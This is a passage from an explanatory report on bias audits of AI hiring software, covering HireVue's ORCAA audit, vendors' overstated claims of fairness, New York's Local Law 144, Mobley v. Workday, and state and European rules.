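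The concern about the questionnaire is one of validity. If a job requires constant contact with strangers, asking applicants how they feel about that may be justified even if autistic applicants score lower on average. Without that requirement, the question excludes people for no benefit. Auditors can't tell which is the case from group outcomes alone.

In March 2025, the ACLU's Colorado branch filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with state and federal civil rights agencies, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning for a HireVue video interview, Intuit refused, and the feedback after her rejection advised her to practice active listening. Both companies denied the claims. HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring for the interview.

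Whether HireVue or the ACLU is right, an auditor has to examine the interview as the applicant experienced it. An audit of the scoring model would have been irrelevant to her case if HireVue is right, and if the ACLU is right about the captions, she was at a disadvantage before any software scored her.

### Why age is missing

The current lawsuit against Workday centers on age, yet most New York audits don't mention it. The city took its categories from a federal form on which large employers report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, but not age. The 1978 Guidelines also state that they don't apply to the laws on age or disability. BABL AI's yearly audits of Pymetrics have no results by age either.

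This is a serious gap for games that measure processing speed, because people tend to slow down with age. Validity research often has the same gap. The students in the stability audit were aged 21 to 40, and the average age in the Yuzu study was 28.

Federal law protects workers aged 40 or over, but an auditor should also compare narrower age bands. Suppose a tool recommends 600 of 1,000 applicants under 40, 220 of 400 aged 40 to 54, and 40 of 100 aged 55 or over. The recommendation rate for all applicants aged 40 or over is 0.87 times the rate for those under 40, but for the oldest group the ratio is only 0.67. Employers rarely ask for a date of birth on an application. A voluntary question about age bands, stored separately from the application, would supply the data without showing recruiters anyone's age. Eightfold's audit of its AI Interviewer inferred ages instead, which allowed it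 to report a result.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

To find out whether a plaintiff could point to a fairer alternative that serves the employer about as well, an auditor has to measure validity and group outcomes on the same set of models. Suppose a vendor has three candidates for a job:

| Model | Correlation with later performance | Lowest impact ratio | Average performance of the top fifth, in standard deviations above all applicants |
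|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

All three models pass the four-fifths rule, so an audit that checks only ratios would not flag model A. But model B gives up almost none of the employer's benefit and selects from the groups at more equal rates. Model C has the best ratio but gives up more than half of the benefit, so an employer could reasonably refuse it.

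In documentation quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Pymetrics tells data scientists to choose the least biased model when validity is equal. Read literally, this rule would keep model A, because its validity is 0.20 and the other model's is 0.19. No employer could reliably measure a difference that small. With 300 hires, even a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance unless the two models rank people almost identically. It would be better to treat models as equally valid when the data can't separate them, and then choose the one with the best ratio.

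The search is also limited by how well it measures validity. The fairer model that Northeastern's auditors built identified fewer of the successful employees than Pymetrics's own model did, but that doesn't show whether using it would have led to worse hires.

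## Comparing the report with the vendor's account

Few applicants, and probably few employers, read an audit report in full. They read the vendor's summary instead, so a misleading one can do more harm than a weak audit. In 2019, Raghavan and colleagues could only record what vendors claimed, but some vendors have since published audits, which makes some checking possible. For each public claim, a reader can look in the report for the sentence that supports it and any that limit it. The limits are usually in the list of exclusions, the auditor's formal opinion and the notes under the tables.

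### Harver's covering note

The bank Standard Chartered hosts Pymetrics's *Understanding Your Assessment* on its website. It consists of a short note followed by BABL AI's full report of July 2025, so anyone can compare the two:

| Covering note | BABL AI's report |
|---|---|
| The yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant" | The audit was for New York's law only. It left out other duties under that law, such as notifying candidates, and did not decide whether the law applied to the tool. |
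| The tools are "fair and unbiased" | The audit "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". |
| The assessments "meet the required standards for fairness" | Harver's bias testing met criteria that BABL AI had written. |
| Candidates have "nearly equal chances of advancing" | Selection rates were similar across sexes and the larger racial groups at the default cutoff, among applicants whose sex or race Harver knew. |

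Only the last claim is close to what the audit found. The first two contradict the report's exclusions, and the third implies that someone requires a particular level of fairness, though New York does not.

The note reproduces the auditor's tables but omits the lines beneath them, which give the number of applicants missing from the calculations. Harver didn't know the race of 317,513 of the 474,711 applicants, or about two-thirds. The ratio for Asian applicants would fall below 0.8 if those applicants had the same racial mix as the rest, the tool recommended fewer than about 44% of the Asian applicants among them, and the rate for Black applicants stayed the same. The tool recommended 54% of the applicants Harver knew to be Asian.

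The note's explanation of statistics is also misleading. To reassure readers that the results are reliable, it states that tests help confirm that differences between groups "are not due to random chance". But a difference that isn't due to chance is a real difference. The gap between Black and Asian applicants is far too large to be due to chance, yet the note's color-coded scale labels any ratio from 0.9 to 1.0 "No Evidence of Bias". BABL AI's criteria have only the 0.8 threshold and no such band.

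An accurate note would have been just as short. It could have read, "BABL AI found that our bias testing met its criteria for New York's law. Among 2024 applicants whose race we knew, the tool recommended 54% to 59% of each large racial group. We did not know the race of two-thirds of applicants, and the audit did not cover age or disability."

### Who wrote it

The note is unsigned, but Harver is the most likely author. The writer refers to "our hiring tools", "our most recent audit" and "our support team", which fits a vendor better than a bank. According to HR Brew's *How recruiting software company Harver is adjusting to the NYC AI law*, Harver planned to supply its clients with impact ratio tables and handle the regulatory work for the tools it configured. Standard Chartered also posts a vendor-written document on a different assessment, which carries the vendor's copyright notice (SHL,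 2026).

BABL AI almost certainly did not write the note. Paramount posted BABL AI's 2023 audit of the same product, and that file opens with the auditor's title page. Someone at Standard Chartered may have edited Harver's text.

The note's intended reader is also unclear. The title suggests applicants, but according to the introduction, the note explains what the audit means for "your hiring process", which suggests employers. Harver may have written the note for its clients, and the bank may have passed it on to applicants unchanged.

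SHL's document is harder to check than Harver's. SHL writes that an independent auditor had access to the underlying data and calculated the ratios, which is a stronger procedure than BABL AI's, but the document doesn't name the auditor or attach a report. It also says the test compares how many people in each group score above the average, while its tables use cutoffs at the 30th and 40th percentiles. SHL says it reviews any ratio below 0.6, a much more lenient threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.8.

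### What Harver claims under its own name

Whoever wrote the covering note, Harver makes similar claims on its own website. On its *Security* page, it describes Pymetrics and its other hiring platform as "independently verified to deliver equitable outcomes" across race, ethnicity and gender, and offers clients the published audits as "Sharable Proof of Fairness". But BABL AI's small audit of the other platform included a ratio of 0.75, and the 2026 outcome study found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the Pymetrics positions it could test.

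Harver's *pymetrics for Game-Based Assessments*, a sales page, describes the games as validated for fairness across gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The 2025 audit has no results by socioeconomic status, and the page doesn't name a study that does. Such a study may exist, so an employer that cares about this should ask Harver for it. The page also says that the games and their validation method "carried over intact" when Harver bought the company in 2022. If so, Harver can't easily dismiss findings from before the purchase as applying to an old product, although it may have replaced individual models.

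Other vendors do the same thing. In a May 2025 press release, HiringBranch, a Canadian company that scores soft skills from conversations, announced that an audit by BABL AI "proves" its assessments are unbiased. BABL AI disclaims any such certification in identical words in its reports on Harver and Eightfold, and very probably did so in its HiringBranch report. The release also doesn't clearly separate the audit from HiringBranch's own analyses, which found no significant differences between native and non-native English speakers, so a reader could easily attribute that finding to BABL AI.

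### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

The best-known dispute over a vendor's account began before New York required audits. In 2020 HireVue, which sells recorded video interviews and games, hired the consultancy ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing). The firm is run by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. ORCAA did the work in April and May, and its eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), is dated December 15.

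ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, the pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including those recruited from college campuses. The software scored candidates' recorded answers and gameplay on eight competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, and the scores determined their ranking. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were eliminated, and a person reviewed the rest.

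The auditors spent much of their time interviewing HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked how the assessment could fail and how a failure would affect them. They then arranged the concerns in a grid, worked with HireVue to rank them, and listed steps to address the most serious.

This approach found problems that someone reading code might have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they had too little content to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue first confirmed that its training data included enough short answers, then had the software score them, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA doesn't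 report whether the software scored these candidates higher or lower than a human reviewer would have, which matters more to the candidates. HireVue also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon the assessment.

ORCAA stated explicitly that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that it had not covered custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict results such as sales or performance reviews. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, so the case was not necessarily typical. To assess validity, it considered whether the software's scores matched those of trained human reviewers or established tests, not whether they predicted job performance. It relied on HireVue's assurances about which fixes were in place and published no impact ratios.

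However, some of ORCAA's own wording was too broad. It wrote that HireVue ensures "every assessment" complies with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, but a review of one use case could not establish that. Its main finding, that the assessments "work as advertised", is also hard to interpret because the report doesn't list the advertising claims.

### What HireVue announced

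HireVue published the report on January 12, 2021. Its press release quoted the audit as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). In ORCAA's report, the sentence begins with "The assessments", meaning the pre-built ones ORCAA had examined. By substituting its own name, HireVue made the conclusion seem to apply to everything it sold. HireVue later named the early-career assessment in the release, but called it "a representative use case", while ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative".

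HireVue made the quotation harder to check than it should have been. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue for the report, which they could read only after accepting a legal agreement. Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, wrote that he had to agree not to share the document in any way. He therefore could not quote the passages that he believed contradicted the favorable sentence HireVue quoted in its press release. Northeastern's auditors avoided this problem by posting their Pymetrics materials on their own page, *Algorithm Audits*.

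### The end of facial analysis

HireVue announced in the same press release that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. It wrote that it had removed the visual component "independently" in early 2020, and ORCAA recorded that the change had begun before its audit. The audit did not lead to that decision, although many readers connected the two announcements.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, explained in interviews why the company dropped facial analysis. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that nonverbal signals contributed only 4% of a model's predictive accuracy, even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker said using them wasn't worth the concern it caused. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, he also said that the decision followed negative news coverage. In 2019, a HireVue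 executive had said that 10% to 30% of competency scores could be tied to facial analysis. If both figures are right, facial analysis affected candidates' scores far more than it improved the model's predictions.

Outside pressure probably played a part. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement (EPIC, 2021). Engler adds that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of HireVue's advisory board, had quit in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis.

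Some HireVue models still used facial analysis in January 2021, because the company was removing it from existing models only as each came up for its annual review. ORCAA recorded people's concerns about facial analysis, for example that the software might flag candidates with head or face coverings more often. It reported no test of facial analysis, so the audit neither cleared it nor found it biased.

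### Audit-washing and the replies

Critics accused HireVue of audit-washing, or using an audit to make a product look more thoroughly examined than it was. Engler wrote that the company seemed more interested in good press than in "legitimate introspection". In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that sells bias monitoring, said that HireVue had turned ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral" and was undermining the whole field. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023) was still reporting the accusation two years later.

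HireVue answered that it had made the report public and that its release specified the scenario ORCAA had audited. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to a broader audit but that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She said they had chosen one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. She told HR Brew that ORCAA had requested specific analyses of data and models and received everything it asked for. Parker told VentureBeat that he disputed the charge of misrepresentation and was proud of the outcome.

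O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not discuss the audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue had released the results reflected a lack of legal standards. He neither defended nor criticized the press release. He suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports the way public companies disclose their finances.

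Engler and Zuloaga disagree about who narrowed the audit. Engler wrote that the report made clear that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations, while Zuloaga says ORCAA wanted the narrow focus. The report doesn't settle this, since it records only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case.

The critics have the better argument about the press release. To its credit, HireVue disclosed which assessment ORCAA had examined. But it changed the subject of the key sentence and described the case as representative, although ORCAA had warned that it might not be. One more sentence quoting ORCAA's statement that the audit was not comprehensive would have prevented most of the dispute.

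HireVue commissioned a second audit, on validity, from the psychologist Richard Landers. He interviewed its scientists and reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documentation. HireVue announced that his audit "affirms the scientific foundation" of its assessments. In the conclusion it quoted, Landers praised the company's job analysis and the resulting evidence of content validity, not any link between scores and later performance.

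### Why the market doesn't correct this

In Brookings' comparison of the HireVue and Pymetrics audits, Engler argues that financial auditing has three safeguards that algorithm auditing lacked in 2021. Investors lose money when an auditor misses fraud, so they care about the auditor's reputation, as Ernst & Young found after missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Professional standards limit the choices an auditor can make. Auditors can be liable if they knowingly or negligently let fraud through. A biased hiring tool, by contrast, rarely ruins the company that sells it, and the applicants it harms usually don't know they were harmed.

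Engler also points out that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depended on its clients did the weaker one. This fits his argument, but two cases can't prove it. Pymetrics may have been more willing to open its code, and ORCAA set out to do a different kind of review. HireVue's announcement that it would continue to work with ORCAA to improve its products is more direct evidence of the dependence he describes, because an auditor that hopes for more work has little reason to correct its client's press release in public.

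New York's law has since created steady demand for audits, but standards for conducting them are still missing. In its June 2026 report on Eightfold's AI Interviewer, BABL AI refers to the "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms.

Brookings recommends that auditors check whether a vendor's advertising describes its product accurately. They should also check what the vendor writes about the audit. A contract could require the auditor's approval of any summary that cites its findings, or let the auditor publish its own one-page summary. Either term would probably have caught both the bracket in HireVue's release and the word "unbiased" in Harver's note.

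### The vendors' side

Vendors can fairly reply that critics focus on the companies that disclose something. As ORCAA noted, most companies had no independent audit at all, and nothing required HireVue to get one. ORCAA also reposted Fortune's praise of HireVue as one of the first to hire an outside auditor and "an example other businesses should follow". Although the eight-page report contained no ratios, outsiders could learn more from it about score gaps, short answers and accents than they could learn about most competitors.

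Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some material confidential. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told VentureBeat that it would be unfair to make companies share all their data and models. Brookings agrees that these don't have to be public. If a vendor published its interview questions or explained how it scores a game, applicants could rehearse, and the scores would mean less. But these reasons don't justify the restrictions on ORCAA's report, which contains no code, interview questions or scoring formulas.

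The argument about deterrence is stronger. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses auditing jobs because a company's lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". Engler, one of HireVue's harshest critics, made a similar point about Amazon's résumé tool. He said people mainly remember that Amazon built a sexist algorithm, not that it found the problem itself, and he thought its reputation might have been just as good if it had never looked.

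The disclosure and the advertising should be judged separately. HireVue deserved credit for publishing the report and criticism for how it described the findings. If one vendor has published a ratio of 0.78 and another has published nothing, an employer should ask the second for the same figures before rejecting the first.

Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* is an example of careful wording. It names the firm that did the analysis and explains that the data came from Workday's own applicants. It adds that the page is "for transparency purposes only" and isn't intended to meet any customer's legal obligations. A customer can tell from this that it still needs results for its own applicants.

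### Common claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a typical New York audit supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "Independently audited" | The auditor's name, the date, the version of the tool, who ran the tests, and the full report | Most of this, though the vendor may have run the tests |
| "Unbiased" | No audit can prove this. A narrower claim needs ratios for each job at the cutoff in use, with ranges and the number of people missing | Ratios by race and sex, often pooled and at one cutoff |
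| "Legally compliant" | A legal review of how a particular employer uses the tool, under each law that applies | Evidence for one requirement of one city's law |
| "Fair to everyone" | Results by age band, tests of the assessment by people with disabilities, and data on any other group the vendor names | Usually nothing beyond race and sex |
| "Predicts performance" | A study comparing applicants' scores with their later work | Nothing |
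| "Fair in your hiring" | Results for the employer's own applicants and jobs | Often only results pooled across employers |

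## What a passed audit changes in law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, a current bias audit lets an employer use the tool in the city but has almost no other legal effect.

### What the city requires after the audit

Even a very low impact ratio does not bar an employer from using the tool. The guidance published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. The city's rules include a sample audit table in which White men have a ratio of 0.47 and Asian women 0.33. The groups in that example are very small, with only 12 Asian women, but it includes no instruction for the employer to investigate.

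The employer must keep the summary on its website until six months after it last uses the tool. Its notice to candidates has to explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The city's rules don't require the employer to provide an alternative process, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

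The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so penalties can reach about $547,500 a year, which is much less than a large discrimination case can cost.

### Why a pass is no defense

Local Law 144 states that it does not limit anyone's right to sue. According to the city's guidance, employers are still subject to federal, state and city discrimination laws, whatever the audit found.

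Even without those statements, a good overall ratio would not be enough. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test as the first step toward promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, and argued that this result cleared it of discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion no matter how many other Black candidates were promoted.

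Although *Teal* concerned one step in a single selection process, its reasoning weakens the defense of an employer that answers a claim about one job with a ratio pooled over hundreds of jobs.

An audit can still be useful evidence. If it covers the job, cutoff and period in dispute and shows similar selection rates across groups, it makes a disparate-impact claim harder to prove. If it shows a low ratio between those rates, it gives the plaintiff numbers that are otherwise hard to get. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the New York law, points out that no federal body had offered a safe harbor to employers that publish audits under a local law. Publishing an audit to comply with the city's law can therefore create evidence for a federal lawsuit against the employer.

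A New York audit also can't help an employer show that its tool is job-related. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, asks in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The employer would need a validity study to answer that question.

An employer that gets a low ratio also has to be careful about the remedy. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results. Changing a model before the next applicants take the assessment is therefore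 safer than discarding results.

### How New York has enforced the law

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports posted by 18 employers and notices to candidates posted by 13.

The other 373 employers, for which the students found no audit, had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules require an audit only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model when only one of them needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether it does. Some of the 373 may not have used a tool in any of these ways, and others may have posted an audit that the students missed. The study's term for this is "null compliance", because outsiders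 can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are violating the law.

An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The study suggests that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the audits it found reported ratios above 0.8. However, more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected later had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering results.

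In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

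These potential violations were unconfirmed. The sample came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with public audits, so it can't show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't, which may be the larger problem.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a good hotline would miss many cases, because applicants often don't learn that a tool scored them unless the employer sends the required notice.

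In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and review audits more thoroughly. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

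Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner soon afterward, and the city gave the department more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement, which seems likely, but it bases this forecast mostly on the department's work on pricing and subscriptions.

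### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case on vendors' liability is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He and the other plaintiffs claim that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies. The rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead and what evidence Workday must share, not whether the tools discriminate.

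Workday does not hire people for its customers, so the plaintiffs needed a legal theory that would make a vendor liable. Judge Rita Lin rejected their first argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because the complaint did not show that it recruited candidates. She accepted their second argument, that Workday could be its customers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that customers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In the same order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate, so the case depends mainly on the tools' effects.

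Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for having an audit. If the agent theory succeeds, any vendor in this market that counts as an employer's agent could be directly liable under federal law. A vendor whose "do not recommend" rating usually ends an application would be more exposed than one whose scores recruiters often ignore.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the plaintiffs' amended claims proceed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't cover out-of-state applicants seeking jobs outside California. Lin allowed those claims because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff linked her rejections to screening based on patterns of medical leave and treatment. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural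 grounds.

Lin has also ruled that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately.

### The fight over Workday's bias tests

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to give the plaintiffs the data from its own bias testing. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

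Workday told reporters that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The plaintiffs can't use the privileged data to check that statement. But a company generally can't withhold evidence as privileged and also rely on it in court, so Workday may have to choose between keeping the tests secret and using them in its defense.

The ruling gives companies a reason to run their most thorough tests through lawyers. DLA Piper already suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their existing audits. Such a review may be a sensible way to find and fix problems, but companies could then publish a minimal audit and keep a more thorough one private.

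### The November filings

Two groups of applicants are at stake. The age claim is a collective action, which people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have done so since Lin gave it preliminary approval in May 2025. The plaintiffs also want her to certify nationwide classes, which would include eligible applicants automatically. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to reject the classes and break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments, none of which the court has ruled on:

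- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them.
- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to set them up, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday says a court would therefore have to examine its role job by job.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from Workday had no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
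- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The first argument is serious, but applicants can't solve the problem it describes, because only Workday and its customers know which applications the software scored. The last argument is weak evidence about bias. Most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so a useful comparison would need rejection rates by group at both sets of employers.

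Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually. Few would find that worth the cost. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC decided to close its pending charges based only on disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued its opinion against the Guidelines.

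Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can go to court even if the agency won't investigate. Without the government's help, she has to find lawyers and statisticians willing to take the case and obtain the hiring data through the court. That favors large cases like *Mobley* over a claim about a single job, even though the Pymetrics outcome study found adverse impact at the level of single jobs.

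States can also enforce their own laws. The executive order directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so some of these laws may face challenges.

Plaintiffs are also bringing claims that don't depend on group outcomes. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether scoring applicants triggers duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. A vendor whose tool has an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group could still lose such a case.

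### Rules in other states

None of the three state laws below requires an independent bias audit, but two of them give employers a reason to test.

| Place | Required audit | Other rules | Effect of testing in a lawsuit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly, by an independent auditor | Published summary and notice to candidates | The audit law gives no protection | Enforced since July 2023 |
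| California | None | Employers keep records for four years | Testing, or its absence, can count as evidence | October 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | None | Notice that the employer uses AI, and no zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups | No specific rule | January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | None | Notice of the tool's name and purpose and the data it uses | A court or the state commission may consider testing | October 1, 2027, for the notice rules |

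California's civil-rights rules are the most useful guide to how much a good test would help an employer legally. They refer to the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.65 and ignored it could be in a weaker legal position than its audit report alone would suggest.

Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend to discriminate. Employers must already give notice, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to give it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

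Connecticut's law also states that using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. According to Mills, that provision takes effect on October 1, 2026, a year before the notice rules.

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to imposing a general duty to test. As passed, it required employers to assess the impact of high-risk tools every year, including the risk of discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and then took up a replacement that focused more on notices and explanations. Employers planning assessments need to work from the current statute, which may differ from the original.

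### Europe and the UK regulator's audits

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. A vendor must manage the risks, examine its training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Vendors can check their own compliance before selling a product, so the law doesn't require an outside auditor. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states backed postponing them to December 2, 2027.

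In Britain, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did its own audits of companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies had agreed to take part. The regulator published its findings in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted in full or in part.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and the regulator told those companies to ask candidates for accurate information instead. Some collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of people who didn't know they were in them.

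An auditor who only calculated impact ratios could miss all of these problems. The British audits had the opposite weakness, because they examined how companies handled personal data and did not set a minimum selection rate for any group. Their one advantage over New York's system was that the companies did not choose or pay their auditor.
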